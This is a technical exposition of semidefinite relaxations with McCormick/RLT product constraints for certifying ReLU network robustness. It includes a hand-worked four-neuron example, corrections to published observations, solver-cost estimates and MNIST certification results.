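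(u_x-x)(y-l_y)\ge0 \;&\Rightarrow\; P[xy] \le l_yP[x] + u_xP[y] - u_xl_y.
\end{aligned}
$$

These are the McCormick inequalities, from *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs* (McCormick, 1976). The first two bound the product from below, and the last two bound it from above.

When $y = x$, the basic relaxation already implies all four inequalities. The last two both become $P[x^2] \le (l+u)P[x] - lu$, which is the relaxation's quadratic bound. The first two become the lifted forms of $(x-l)^2 \ge 0$ and $(u-x)^2 \ge 0$, which any positive semidefinite matrix satisfies. Anstreicher (2007), in *Semidefinite Programming versus the Reformulation-Linearization Technique for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming*, notes that squaring any linear inequality adds nothing to a semidefinite program.

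### What each method removes

For two different variables, neither method makes the other unnecessary. Positive semidefiniteness limits how far a lifted product can stray from the product of the lifted values:

$$\big|P[xy] - P[x]P[y]\big| \le \sqrt{\big(P[x^2]-P[x]^2\big)\big(P[y^2]-P[y]^2\big)} .$$

Suppose both variables range over $[0,1]$, with $P[x] = 0.1$ and $P[y] = 0.5$, and both lifted squares are as large as the quadratic bounds allow, at 0.1 and 0.5. Semidefiniteness then permits any $P[xy]$ from $-0.1$ to $0.2$, and the McCormick inequalities narrow this to $0$ to $0.1$. If instead $P[x] = P[y] = 0.5$ and both lifted squares are 0.25, the McCormick inequalities permit any $P[xy]$ from $0$ to $0.5$, while semidefiniteness forces it to be exactly 0.25.

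Anstreicher measures the overlap between product constraints and semidefiniteness by volume. For two variables in $[0,1]$, the values, squares and product form a region in five dimensions. The product constraints alone leave a volume of 1/60, and adding semidefiniteness reduces it by 75%, to 1/240. He cites a theorem from joint work with Samuel Burer that the remaining region is the convex hull of the true points, so no further convex constraint on these entries can help. The share that semidefiniteness removes depends on the values of the two variables. It is eight ninths when both are 0.5, but only about a fifth when they are 0.01 and 0.1, so the product constraints provide most of the tightening near a corner of the box.

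With more variables, combining the product constraints with semidefiniteness is no longer guaranteed to be exact, but it can still give tight bounds. On 15 nonconvex quadratic problems with 30 variables in a box, the average gap to the true optimum was 76.94% with product constraints alone, 5.58% with semidefiniteness and the quadratic bounds, and 0.41% with all of them together. On eight of the 15, the combined gap was zero to two decimals. Each combined bound took more than 200 seconds to compute, compared with about one second for each separate bound. The combination does not always help. When Anstreicher bounded how far apart up to 50 points can lie in a square, adding the product constraints to the semidefinite program did not change the bound. Since the improvement depends on the problem, it has to be measured for ReLU networks.

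### The products available in a ReLU layer

A neuron offers more inequalities than its bounds. Take an unstable neuron with pre-activation $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Its activation $x$ is nonnegative and so is its slack, $s = x - z$. The triangle cut adds a third nonnegative quantity, the distance from $x$ up to the triangle's upper line:

$$t = \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l} - x .$$

Any two of these bounds can be multiplied, whether they come from the same neuron or from two different neurons $j$ and $k$. In the matrix of a whole layer's products, same-neuron products give the diagonal entries and products of different neurons give the off-diagonal entries. The table compares each product with the basic relaxation plus triangle cuts.

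| Product | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound × lower bound, same layer | implied: a square | new |
| Upper bound × upper bound, same layer | implied: a square | new |
| Lower bound × upper bound, same layer | already present as the quadratic bound | new |
| Bound × bound, adjacent layers | none: the two variables always differ | new |
| Activation × slack | already present as the ReLU equation | new |
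| Slack × slack | implied: a square | new |
| Triangle distance × activation | implied by the ReLU equation and the quadratic bound | new |
| Triangle distance × triangle distance | implied: a square | new |

In general, every off-diagonal entry is new. The diagonal entries are already implied except in the last hidden layer. The basic relaxation lacks the quadratic bound there, so the product of the lower and upper bounds is new and worth including.

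Only the triangle distance times the activation needs any algebra. Multiply $t$ by the same neuron's $x$ and use the ReLU equation to replace $xz$ with $x^2$:

$$(u-l)\,x\,t \;=\; u\,xz - ul\,x - (u-l)x^2 \;=\; -l\,x(u-x) .$$

Since $-l$ is positive, this is just the quadratic output bound again, multiplied by a constant.

Some off-diagonal products become unnecessary once others are in the program. For two neurons in the same layer,

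$$(u_j - x_j)\,x_k \;=\; t_j\,x_k + \frac{u_j}{u_j-l_j}\,(u_j - z_j)\,x_k .$$

If $u_j$ comes from interval arithmetic, then $u_j - z_j$ is a sum, with nonnegative weights, of distances between the previous layer's variables and their bounds. The last term is then a weighted sum of adjacent-layer products. A program that contains those products and the triangle-times-activation products therefore implies that $x_k$ times the distance from $x_j$ to its upper bound is nonnegative. With a sharper $u_j$, $u_j - z_j$ is smaller than that sum, so the implication can fail.

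The products also differ in how many entries they involve. A product of two bounds involves one product entry, while a product of two slacks in the first hidden layer contains $z_j z_k$, which expands into every pair of pixels, about 308,000 entries for an MNIST image if no weight is zero. Some relaxations have no entry for the product of two neurons. For example, the one that Chiu and colleagues start from gives each neuron its own $3\times3$ matrix, built from the constant, the activation and the slack.

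### A published disagreement

Two papers reached opposite conclusions about whether RLT helps. Ma and Sojoudi find only two linear inequalities per layer in the basic relaxation, $x \ge 0$ and $x \ge z$. They argue that the relaxation already contains every product of these except the slack $x - z$ times itself. Their Proposition 1 proves that the basic relaxation implies that the diagonal entries of that product are nonnegative. Their proof uses Schur complements, but the result also follows from the vector picture, where the lifted $(x-z)^2$ is the squared length of $\vec x - \vec z$ and so cannot be negative. They conclude that RLT cuts "will only increase computation time without reducing the relaxation gap".

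Lan and colleagues added RLT cuts to the layered relaxation, which tightened the bounds. On the 6×100 network, for instance, the certified share rose from 60% to 82% with the same interval bounds.

The proposition is correct, but it covers only diagonal entries, so it doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Ma and Sojoudi set the off-diagonal entries aside because those terms do not appear in the original quadratic problem. No linear constraint in the basic relaxation includes the product of two activations in the same layer, but positive semidefiniteness ties that entry to the rest of the matrix, so restricting it can restrict the entries that the objective uses.

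The list of two inequalities also omits the bounds $x \ge l$ and $x \le u$. The basic relaxation writes them as quadratic constraints, so a count of its linear constraints misses them, but they are linear and can be multiplied like any others. Lan and colleagues' experiments used products of bounds between adjacent layers, which Proposition 1 does not consider. The two results are therefore compatible, and the proposition is not a reason to skip RLT.

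### Testing the four observations

Lan and colleagues state four observations about which products are implied, but give no written proofs. Two are wrong for off-diagonal entries.

According to Observation 1, the bound products imply the weaker constraints $P[x]\,l^\top \le P[xx^\top] \le P[x]\,u^\top$, where $x$ here stacks two adjacent layers. For products between the layers, this is correct when all lower bounds are nonnegative. For example, the first McCormick inequality gives $P[xy] \ge l_yP[x] + l_x(P[y]-l_y)$, and the last term is nonnegative, so $P[xy] \ge l_yP[x]$.

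According to Observation 2, the quadratic bounds and positive semidefiniteness already imply the lower-bound product $P[x_jx_k] \ge l_kP[x_j]$ for two variables in the same layer. This is true on the diagonal, where semidefiniteness gives $P[x^2] \ge P[x]^2$ and the quadratic bound keeps $P[x]$ at or above $l$, so $P[x^2] \ge l\,P[x]$. The argument does not extend to off-diagonal entries, which can be negative in a positive semidefinite matrix. The earlier pair of variables on $[0,1]$, with values 0.1 and 0.5, is a counterexample because their lifted product could be $-0.1$, while the lower-bound product requires at least $0$.

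Observation 3 is the same claim for slack times slack. The error probably comes from the two meanings of $\ge$ for matrices. If $s$ is the vector of slacks in a layer, the lifted version of $ss^\top$ is always positive semidefinite, but the constraint requires every entry to be nonnegative, which does not follow. The two-neuron network from the 2018 paper is a counterexample, since the solution behind its loose bound of $2.41\epsilon$ gives the product of the two slacks a negative value. Reversing the signs of all the weights turns slacks into activations, so the same solution also refutes Observation 2 for hidden neurons.

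According to the second half of Observation 3, the program also implies the product of two triangle distances. This is false too, because for two neurons with separate inputs in $[-1,1]$, the basic relaxation with triangle cuts allows a lifted value of $-1/8$ for that product.

Observation 4 is correct that the triangle-times-activation product adds new constraints off the diagonal but is already implied on the diagonal. Lan and colleagues attribute the diagonal redundancy to the ReLU equation alone, but the calculation above also needs the quadratic output bound.

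None of these mistakes makes a certificate unsound. Wrongly calling a constraint implied only means leaving it out, which makes the relaxation looser. The final program also omits two products that the observations never mention: activation times slack for two different neurons, and upper bound times upper bound, which gives the second McCormick inequality. For two variables on $[0,1]$ with lifted values and squares all equal to 0.9, semidefiniteness allows a product as low as 0.72, and the lower-bound product only requires it to be nonnegative. The missing McCormick inequality would raise this minimum to 0.8.

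A separate mistake could make a certificate unsound. Lan and colleagues assume that every lower bound is nonnegative, but set the pixels' lower bounds to $\bar x - \epsilon$. A black pixel has $\bar x = 0$, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ it ranges over $[-0.1, 0.1]$. Their within-layer cut for the input, $P[x_jx_k] \le u_kP[x_j]$, fails when two such pixels equal $-0.1$, because the product is $0.01$ and the right-hand side is $-0.01$, so the cut would remove a valid input. A user can restrict the pixels to nonnegative values or use the third McCormick inequality, which is valid for bounds of either sign and is tighter when $l_j$ is positive. The published experiments are unaffected because they used only products between layers.

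A larger relaxation does imply the off-diagonal products. Brown and colleagues prove that multiplying two linear inequalities adds nothing if the matrix includes a slack variable for each inequality, the program contains each resulting equality and its square, and every matrix entry is nonnegative. The first two conditions make the product of the inequalities equal to a matrix entry, and the third, which the basic relaxation lacks, makes that entry nonnegative.

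### New products that cannot improve the bound

Adding a product constraint that is not already implied can still leave the bound unchanged. This happens for products of inequalities from two different neurons when the network has one hidden layer and no two neurons share an input. We can solve the relaxation separately for each neuron together with its inputs, then combine the solutions into one matrix by setting every cross-neuron entry to the product of the two lifted values. This matrix is positive semidefinite, and the objective is unchanged. It also satisfies all the cross-neuron product constraints, because each one lifts to the product of two nonnegative numbers. Some feasible matrices violate these constraints, so they are not implied, but none of those matrices has a worse objective value than the combined matrix.

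*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) uses a similar separation for DeepSDP, the certificate of Fazlyab and colleagues. When the inputs form a box and the weight matrix is diagonal, the paper reduces the question of whether the relaxation is exact to the single-neuron case.

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, represent coupling between neurons as a graph with an edge between any two unstable neurons that share an input. They prove exactness for networks in which each neuron has at most one neighbor, but they need a stronger relaxation, whose certificates use polynomials of degree four. They also require that the shared inputs affect both neurons through a single common quantity, and that each neuron's private inputs can turn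 it on or off whatever values the shared inputs take. In a fully connected image classifier, almost every pair of unstable neurons in the first hidden layer shares inputs, so these theorems don't apply and cross-neuron products may help.

Constraints can also come from the first-order optimality conditions, which the worst-case input must satisfy. For nonconvex quadratic programs, Yıldırım (2025) showed in *Relaxations of KKT Conditions do not Strengthen Finite RLT and SDP-RLT Bounds* that adding these conditions does not improve a finite bound, whether it comes from product constraints alone or from product constraints combined with semidefiniteness. The theorem may not carry over to ReLU networks, because verification has quadratic constraints as well as a linear objective, but it is a reason to test such constraints on a few images before using them on all.

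## A small network worked by hand

A network with four neurons is small enough to check every number on paper, and product constraints close its relaxation gap completely. It has one input $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

Since $a - b$ always equals $x$, the second layer repeats the first and $c$ always equals $a$. The property to prove is $c - a \le 0$. Since $c - a$ is always 0, any positive upper bound on it equals the relaxation gap.

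The output layer takes input only from the last hidden layer, so the fourth neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, passes $a$ to it. This neuron is always active, and the triangle cut makes its lifted value equal to $P[a]$, so the objective can use $P[a]$. Interval arithmetic puts $a$, $b$ and $c$ in $[0, 1]$ and the pre-activation $a - b$ in $[-1, 1]$. With these bounds, the linear program's upper bound on $c - a$ is 0.5, attained at $x = a = b = 0$ with $c$ at the largest value its triangle relaxation allows.

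### Step 1: a false solution

Consider this lifted matrix, with rows and columns in the order $1, x, a, b$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.25 & -0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 & -0.125 \\ 0.25 & -0.25 & -0.125 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

It satisfies every linear constraint of the basic relaxation, and the triangle cuts as well:

| Constraint | Values in the matrix |
|---|---|
| Input bound, $P[x^2] \le 1$ | $0.5 \le 1$ |
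| $P[a] \ge 0$ and $P[a] \ge P[x]$ | $0.25 \ge 0$ for both |
| $P[b] \ge 0$ and $P[b] \ge -P[x]$ | $0.25 \ge 0$ for both |
| ReLU equation for $a$, $P[a^2] = P[ax]$ | $0.25 = 0.25$ |
| ReLU equation for $b$, $P[b^2] = -P[bx]$ | $0.25 = 0.25$ |
| Output bounds, $P[a^2] \le P[a]$ and $P[b^2] \le P[b]$ | $0.25 \le 0.25$ for both |
| Triangle cuts, $P[a] \le (1 + P[x])/2$ and $P[b] \le (1 - P[x])/2$ | $0.25 \le 0.5$ for both |

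It is also positive semidefinite, because its entries are the dot products of four vectors:

$$\vec e = (1, 0, 0), \quad \vec x = \big(0, \tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}, 0\big), \quad \vec a = \big(\tfrac14, \tfrac{\sqrt2}{4}, \tfrac14\big), \quad \vec b = \big(\tfrac14, -\tfrac{\sqrt2}{4}, -\tfrac14\big).$$

The only wrong entry is $P[ab] = -0.125$. A mixture of true runs with $x = 1$ a quarter of the time, $x = -1$ a quarter of the time and $x = 0$ otherwise has the same matrix, except that $P[ab] = 0$.

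The wrong entry does its damage in the second layer. The lifted square of the pre-activation $a - b$ is $P[a^2] + P[b^2] - 2P[ab]$, which is 0.75 here and 0.5 in the mixture. A larger square gives a larger sphere for $\vec c$. The top of that sphere is $\vec c = (\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}, \tfrac{\sqrt2}{4}, \tfrac14)$, which adds these entries to the matrix:

$$P[c] = 0.433, \quad P[c^2] = 0.375, \quad P[cx] = 0.25, \quad P[ca] = 0.2958, \quad P[cb] = -0.0792 .$$

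The ReLU equation for $c$ holds, since $P[ca] - P[cb] = 0.375$. The output bound, $0.375 \le 0.433$, and the triangle cut, $0.433 \le 0.5$, also hold. The relaxation's bound on $c - a$ is therefore at least $0.433 - 0.25 = 0.183$.

Two product constraints would have rejected this matrix. One is $ab \ge 0$, and the other requires the product of the slacks $a - x$ and $b + x$ to be nonnegative. In the matrix, $P[ab] = -0.125$, and the slack product is

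$$P[ab] + P[ax] - P[bx] - P[x^2] = -0.125 + 0.25 + 0.25 - 0.5 = -0.125 .$$

The basic relaxation with triangle cuts therefore implies neither constraint, contrary to Observations 2 and 3 of Lan and colleagues. The other cross-neuron products in this layer, $a(b + x)$ and $b(a - x)$, both equal $+0.125$, so requiring them to be nonnegative would not have removed the false solution.

The matrix above has round entries but is not the worst case. Let $s = P[a] + P[b]$. The sphere formula for $c$ gives

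$$P[c] - P[a] \;\le\; \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{P[(a-b)^2]} - s\Big).$$

The output bounds give $P[a^2] + P[b^2] \le s$, and positive semidefiniteness gives $P[(a+b)^2] \ge s^2$. Together they imply $P[(a-b)^2] \le 2s - s^2$. The right-hand side is then largest at $s = 1 - 1/\sqrt2$, where it equals $(\sqrt2 - 1)/2$, or about 0.207. With $\vec e = (1, 0)$, these vectors attain it:

$$\vec x = (0, 0.414), \quad \vec a = (0.146, 0.354), \quad \vec b = (0.146, -0.354), \quad \vec c = (0.354, 0.354).$$

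So the exact bound before any products is 0.207.

### Step 2: two products within the first layer

Now require both $P[ab]$ and the lifted slack product to be nonnegative. Expanding both sides verifies the identity

$$(a - b - x)^2 = a(a - x) + b(b + x) - ab - (a - x)(b + x).$$

The first two terms on the right vanish by the ReLU equations. After lifting,

$$P[(a-b-x)^2] = -P[ab] - P[(a-x)(b+x)] \le -P[ab] \le 0 .$$

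A lifted square cannot be negative, so every quantity in this line is zero. In particular, $P[ab] = 0$ and the vector $\vec a - \vec b - \vec x$ has length zero, so $a - b = x$ holds throughout the lifted problem, including in every product. In the false solution from Step 1, this square was $0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25$.

With $P[ab] = 0$, the lifted square of $a - b$ is at most $s$, and the bound from the sphere formula becomes $(\sqrt s - s)/2$. Its largest value is $1/8$, at $s = 1/4$. A weighted sum certifies the same number:

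$$\tfrac18 - (c - a) = ab + \tfrac12 a(1-a) + \tfrac12 b(1-b) - 2c(c-a+b) + 2\Big(c - \tfrac{a-b}{2} - \tfrac14\Big)^2 .$$

The new constraint $ab \ge 0$ has weight 1, the two output bounds have weight $\tfrac12$, and the ReLU equation for $c$ has weight $-2$.

No smaller bound is possible yet, because this matrix, in the order $1, x, a, b, c$, is still feasible:

$$\frac{1}{32}\begin{pmatrix} 32 & 0 & 4 & 4 & 8 \\ 0 & 8 & 4 & -4 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 & 4 & 0 & 3 \\ 4 & -4 & 0 & 4 & -1 \\ 8 & 4 & 3 & -1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

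Here $\vec x = \vec a - \vec b$ and $\vec c = \tfrac12\vec x + \tfrac14\vec e$ are linear combinations of $\vec e$, $\vec a$ and $\vec b$, so the matrix is positive semidefinite if its block for $1, a, b$ is. The leading principal minors of that block are $1$, $7/64$ and $3/256$. All are positive, so the block is positive definite. The objective value is $8/32 - 4/32 = 1/8$, so the best bound is exactly $1/8$.

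### Step 3: two products between the layers

Both $a$ and $c$ now apply a ReLU to the same $x$, so $\vec a$ and $\vec c$ lie on the same sphere. The remaining gap arises because the constraints so far do not require them to be the same point. Two more valid products connect them, $cb \ge 0$ and $(c - a + b)a \ge 0$, where the second multiplies the slack of $c$ by $a$. The matrix above violates both, since each left-hand side equals $-1/32$.

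The lifted square of $c - a$ follows from another identity:

$$(c - a)^2 = c(c - a + b) + ab - cb - (c - a + b)a .$$

The first term on the right vanishes by the ReLU equation for $c$, and $P[ab] = 0$ by Step 2. The last two terms are at most zero, so $P[(c-a)^2] \le 0$. The lifted square cannot be negative, so it is zero and $\vec c = \vec a$. Every feasible solution of the relaxation now has $P[c] = P[a]$, and the bound is exactly 0.

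### The contribution of each product

The products do not make separate contributions that add up. Solving the problem with different subsets gives:

| Products required to be nonnegative | Best upper bound on $c - a$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.207 |
| $(a-x)(b+x)$ | 0.207 |
| $ab$ | 0.125 |
| $ab$ and $(a-x)(b+x)$ | 0.125 |
| $ab$, $(a-x)(b+x)$ and $cb$ | 0.125 |
| $ab$, $(a-x)(b+x)$ and $(c-a+b)a$ | 0.125 |
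| $ab$, $cb$ and $(c-a+b)a$ | between 0.07 and 0.125 |
| $(a-x)(b+x)$, $cb$ and $(c-a+b)a$ | 0 |
| All four | 0 |

The slack product does nothing alone, because the solution that attains 0.207 already satisfies it, with a value of about 0.018. Yet the bound cannot reach 0 without it. Without the slack product, the other three constraints allow this solution:

- $P[x] = 0$ and $P[x^2] \approx 0.303$;
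- $P[a]$, $P[b]$, $P[a^2]$, $P[b^2]$, $P[ax]$, $-P[bx]$ and $P[cx]$ all equal to 0.12;
- $P[ab] = 0.025$ and $P[cb] = 0$;
- $P[c] = 0.19$ and $P[c^2] = P[ca] = 0.095$.

Its objective is $0.19 - 0.12 = 0.07$. A user who tested products one at a time would have discarded a constraint that is necessary for the final proof.

By contrast, the product $ab$ lowers the bound more than any other step within the first layer, but it becomes unnecessary once the other three are present. By the identity in Step 2, a nonnegative slack product already forces $P[ab] \le 0$, which is all that Step 3 uses.

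Both three-product rows that include $ab$ and the slack product stay at 0.125 because the relaxation can set one of the first two neurons to zero. One example is $\vec b = 0$ and $\vec x = \vec a$, with $P[a] = P[a^2] = 0.25$. Then $P[c]$ can be 0.375, and only $(c-a+b)a \ge 0$ rules this out. The same solution satisfies all the products that Lan and colleagues add, which include $cb \ge 0$ but not the other three, so their full program cannot get below 0.125 on this network.

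### A bound of zero and its weights

Combining the identities from Steps 2 and 3, and leaving out the terms that vanish by the ReLU equations, gives

$$-(c-a)^2 = cb + (c-a+b)a + (a-x)(b+x) + (a-b-x)^2 .$$

For any $\varepsilon > 0$, this turns into a certificate that $c - a \le \varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon - (c - a) = \frac{\big(2\varepsilon - (c-a)\big)^2}{4\varepsilon} - \frac{(c-a)^2}{4\varepsilon} .$$

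Each of the three products gets weight $1/(4\varepsilon)$, which is 250 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

No finite weights certify a bound of exactly zero. Since $c - a$ is zero on every true run, every term in such a certificate would also have to be zero there. The only such terms are purely quadratic, and they cannot add up to the linear expression $a - c$. A numerical solver will therefore tend to return a small positive number instead of 0. This matters little for a robustness query whose true margin is well above zero, but a property that holds only with equality may remain unproved.

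### Why larger networks need more

We chose the four products because we knew in advance that $a - b = x$ and $c = a$. A trained classifier rarely has such identities, and the error in the false solution can be spread over many entries. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, each with its own activation and slack products, and the ablation above shows that the useful products may help only in combination.

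Known exactness theorems are of little help in choosing them. The theorem of Azuma and colleagues on pairs of neurons that share inputs doesn't cover even the first layer of this network, because $a$ and $b$ have no private inputs.

Adding every product of two inequalities would not guarantee a zero gap either. Zhang notes that exact certification is NP-hard in general, while a semidefinite program of this size can be solved to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time. Some networks must therefore keep a gap unless P equals NP. In experiments on small networks in *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026), a relaxation that contains all such products matched the exact answer in 95% of cases.

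Linear methods that relax several neurons together have a related limit. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that these methods remain inexact for some networks, even when they describe any finite number of neurons and layers as tightly as possible. Splitting the input region into convex pieces, or adding specially designed ReLU neurons to the network, can restore exactness. The theorem does not directly cover semidefinite product constraints.

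## Choosing how many product constraints to add, and their cost

A trained classifier can have a million candidate products, so the user needs a rule for choosing among them. Each product adds a constraint to the program, and some also require the solver to use larger matrices.

### Which products enlarge the matrix

A product constraint needs a matrix entry for each product of variables it contains. Under the layer decomposition, each lifted matrix covers two adjacent layers and already has entries for all products within and between them, so constraining these products does not enlarge the matrices. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* makes the same point about DeepSDP, where adding constraints between adjacent layers does not disturb the decomposition. Products of a pixel and a first-layer neuron also fit the finer decomposition, which has one block per pixel.

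The product of a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 3 has no entry in any block. Allowing all such products requires merging layers 1, 2 and 3 into one block. With 100 neurons per layer, the block grows from 201 rows to 301, and work that scales with the cube of its size more than triples. If only a few neurons of layer 1 matter, copying them into the block for layers 2 and 3 takes less computation. Each copy adds one row and 102 equalities, which make the copied neuron's shared entries equal in the two blocks.

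### Counting the constraints

The program of Lan and colleagues uses only products that fit the existing blocks. Let the earlier layer of a pair have $n$ neurons and the later one $n'$. For each neuron in one layer and each neuron in the other, the program has every McCormick inequality except the product of the two upper bounds, which makes $3nn'$ inter-layer cuts. Within the later layer, each ordered pair of different neurons gets two cuts, one from an upper bound and one from the triangle. The total is

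$$3nn' + 2n'(n'-1) = 2n'^2 + 3nn' - 2n' .$$

This count is 49,800 for two layers of 100 neurons and about 5.24 million for two layers of 1,024. The block that contains the input also gets $n_0^2 - n_0$ cuts on pairs of pixels, which is 613,872 for an MNIST image.

An inter-layer cut involves at most three matrix entries. A triangle cut multiplied by an activation contains a whole row of weights, so it can involve 102 entries at width 100.

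### What the solver pays

Interior-point solvers such as MOSEK improve the solution over a series of iterations. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2023), in *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification*, give the standard estimate for one iteration:

$$O(n^3m + n^2m^2 + m^3) \text{ time} \quad\text{and}\quad O(n^2 + m^2) \text{ memory}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of rows in the largest lifted matrix, not the width of a layer, and $m$ is the number of equality constraints. Inequalities also count toward $m$, because the modelling software turns each one into an equality with an extra variable. *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023) uses the same estimate.

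In each iteration, the solver sets up and solves a system of $m$ linear equations. The first two terms cover computing the system's coefficients, and $m^3$ covers solving it. When $m$ is well below $n$, doubling the number of constraints doubles the time. Between $n$ and $n^2$, the middle term dominates and doubling $m$ quadruples the time. Above $n^2$, doubling $m$ multiplies the time by eight.

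For the 6×100 network, the largest block has 885 rows. Without products, the program has about 23,900 constraints before any neurons are removed, most of them equalities that keep the blocks in agreement. The estimate then predicts:

| Products added | Constraints added | Time per iteration, relative to no products | Memory for the $m \times m$ system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2.3 GB |
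| 10% of inter-layer cuts | 35,400 | 6 | 14 GB |
| 20% of inter-layer cuts | 70,800 | 17 | 36 GB |
| All inter-layer cuts | 355,200 | 350 | 575 GB |
| All cuts, including those within layers | 1,068,072 | 4,700 | 4.8 TB |

The memory column assumes the solver stores half of a symmetric matrix with no zeros. Lan and colleagues' machine had 128 GB of memory, so by this estimate the full set would have exceeded it before the running time became impractical.

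### Adding the cuts in rounds

Lan and colleagues add the cuts gradually:

1. For each neuron in the later layer, sort the neurons of the earlier layer by the absolute value of their weights into it, largest first.
2. Choose an increasing list of fractions, such as 10% and 20%.
3. For each later neuron, add the three inter-layer cuts for that fraction of the earlier neurons, starting at the top of the order.
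4. Solve the program. If the bound is positive, the property is proved and the search stops.
5. Otherwise move to the next fraction and solve again, until the list or the allowed number of rounds runs out.

At width 100, a fraction of 20% means that each neuron in the later layer gets cuts with 20 neurons in the earlier layer, so a pair of layers gets $3 \times 20 \times 100 = 6{,}000$ cuts instead of 49,800. Each round keeps the previous round's cuts, so the bound never gets worse, and the user can stop after any round with a sound bound.

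The algorithm leaves out all cuts within a layer. Lan and colleagues explain that weights connect neurons in different layers, so the weights give no direct way to rank pairs in the same layer. The omitted cuts can still be useful. In the worked example, no bound below 0.125 was possible without a product within the first layer.

### Does weight size pick the right cuts?

Lan and colleagues argue that an input with a larger weight has more influence on the neuron, so cuts on that input remove more false solutions. They illustrate this with the neuron $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1 - x_2 + 0.1)$, whose two inputs range over $[0,1]$. The input $x_2$ has the larger weight in absolute value, and in their plot the cuts on $yx_2$ alone remove nearly as much of the feasible region as the cuts on $yx_1$ and $yx_2$ together.

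Two points in that region confirm the order. At $P[x_1] = 0$ and $P[x_2] = 0.5$, the relaxation with the triangle cut allows an output of about 0.12, while mixtures of true runs reach only 0.05. The cut $yx_2 \ge 0$ lowers the limit to exactly 0.05, and the cuts on $yx_1$ change nothing. At $P[x_1] = 0.5$ and $P[x_2] = 1$, the neuron is always off, but the relaxation allows an output of about 0.023. The cuts on $yx_1$ remove this error, but those on $yx_2$ do not. The input with the larger weight accounts for the larger error, but removing both errors requires both sets of cuts.

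However, the rule depends on how the inputs are scaled, which this example does not show because both inputs have the same range. Suppose that $x_2$ is itself the output of a ReLU. Multiplying that neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 does not change the network's output, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. But $x_2$ now ranges over $[0, 10]$ and its weight is $-0.1$, so the algorithm would rank $x_1$ first and choose the less useful cuts. Ranking by the weight's absolute value times the width of the input's interval, $|w|(u-l)$, avoids this problem. The two rankings agree for pixels unless the user clips them to their legal range, because every unclipped pixel has the same interval width of $2\epsilon$.

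A script can also choose cuts using the previous round's solution, which contains a value for every product entry within a block. It checks every unused cut against these values with simple arithmetic and adds those that the solution violates most. This ranks cuts within a layer as easily as cuts between layers. If the solution violates none of the unused cuts, the script can stop, because adding all of them would leave the bound unchanged.

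On the worked example, this rule closes the gap in two rounds of additions. The solution given there for the bound of 0.207 violates three of the four products. Adding those three leaves the bound at 0.07 or more. Since all four force it to 0, the new solution must violate the fourth, the slack product that seemed useless when tested alone. Lan and colleagues did not try selection by violation, so their work does not show how well it performs on trained networks.

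### Random networks: the first 20% helps most

In their first experiment, Lan and colleagues measured how the benefit changes with the fraction of inter-layer cuts added. They generated random networks with two inputs and two outputs and computed an outer boundary for the set of possible outputs. One group of networks had 4, 6, 8 or 10 hidden layers of 15 neurons, and the other had three layers of 10, 15, 50 or 100 neurons. For each network, they raised the fraction from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and recorded how much the enclosed region shrank and how much the runtime grew.

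The first 20% of the cuts produced most of the tightening. Beyond that, each step tightened the region less and added more runtime. The cuts helped deeper networks more because the relaxation without products was looser for them. Varying the width gave very similar results.

The 20% figure may not apply to image classifiers. The algorithm rounds the number of selected neurons down, and 20% of two inputs rounds to zero, so the first 20% contained no cuts on the inputs. On the 6×100 image classifier, 46,800 of the 70,800 cuts at that fraction involve pixels. Lan and colleagues stopped at 20% in their image experiments, so they did not measure the gain from a larger fraction.

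### MNIST networks

The second experiment used the first 100 MNIST test images, with rounds at 10% and 20%. Each accuracy cell gives the certified accuracy of LayerSDP, which has no products, followed by the result with products.

| Network | PGD accuracy | Interval bounds | Symbolic bounds | Solver time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against PGD | 94% | 80% → 88% | 91% → 94% | 2,164 s → 3,622 s |
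| Trained with a linear relaxation | 80% | 80% → 80% | 80% → 80% | 145 s → 159 s |
| Trained with a gradient bound | 84% | 80% → 84% | 84% → 84% | 4,373 s → 11,141 s |
| 6×100 | 91% | 60% → 82% | 75% → 90% | 1,900 s → 3,297 s |
| 9×100 | 86% | 22% → 56% | 35% → 70% | 7,119 s → 10,800 s |
| 8×1024, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 89% | not reported → 82% | not reported | 2,932 s → 5,883 s |
| 8×1024, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 26% | not reported → 26% | not reported | 469 s → 761 s |

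The times are estimates from five images with interval bounds. The symbolic results without products come from Batten and colleagues.

Products helped most on the deeper networks, where the relaxation had the most room to improve. On 9×100, products alone raised certified accuracy from 22% to 56%, far more than sharper bounds alone, and the two together reached 70%. On the network trained against PGD, sharper bounds reached 91% and products 88%. Sharper bounds are the better first step because they add no constraints to the program, but they do not replace products on the deep networks.

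On the network trained with a linear relaxation, every image that withstood the attack already had a certificate without the products, so adding them only increased the running time. Lan and colleagues started at 10%. Trying 0% first would avoid products on every image that does not need them, but would require one more solve on each of the others.

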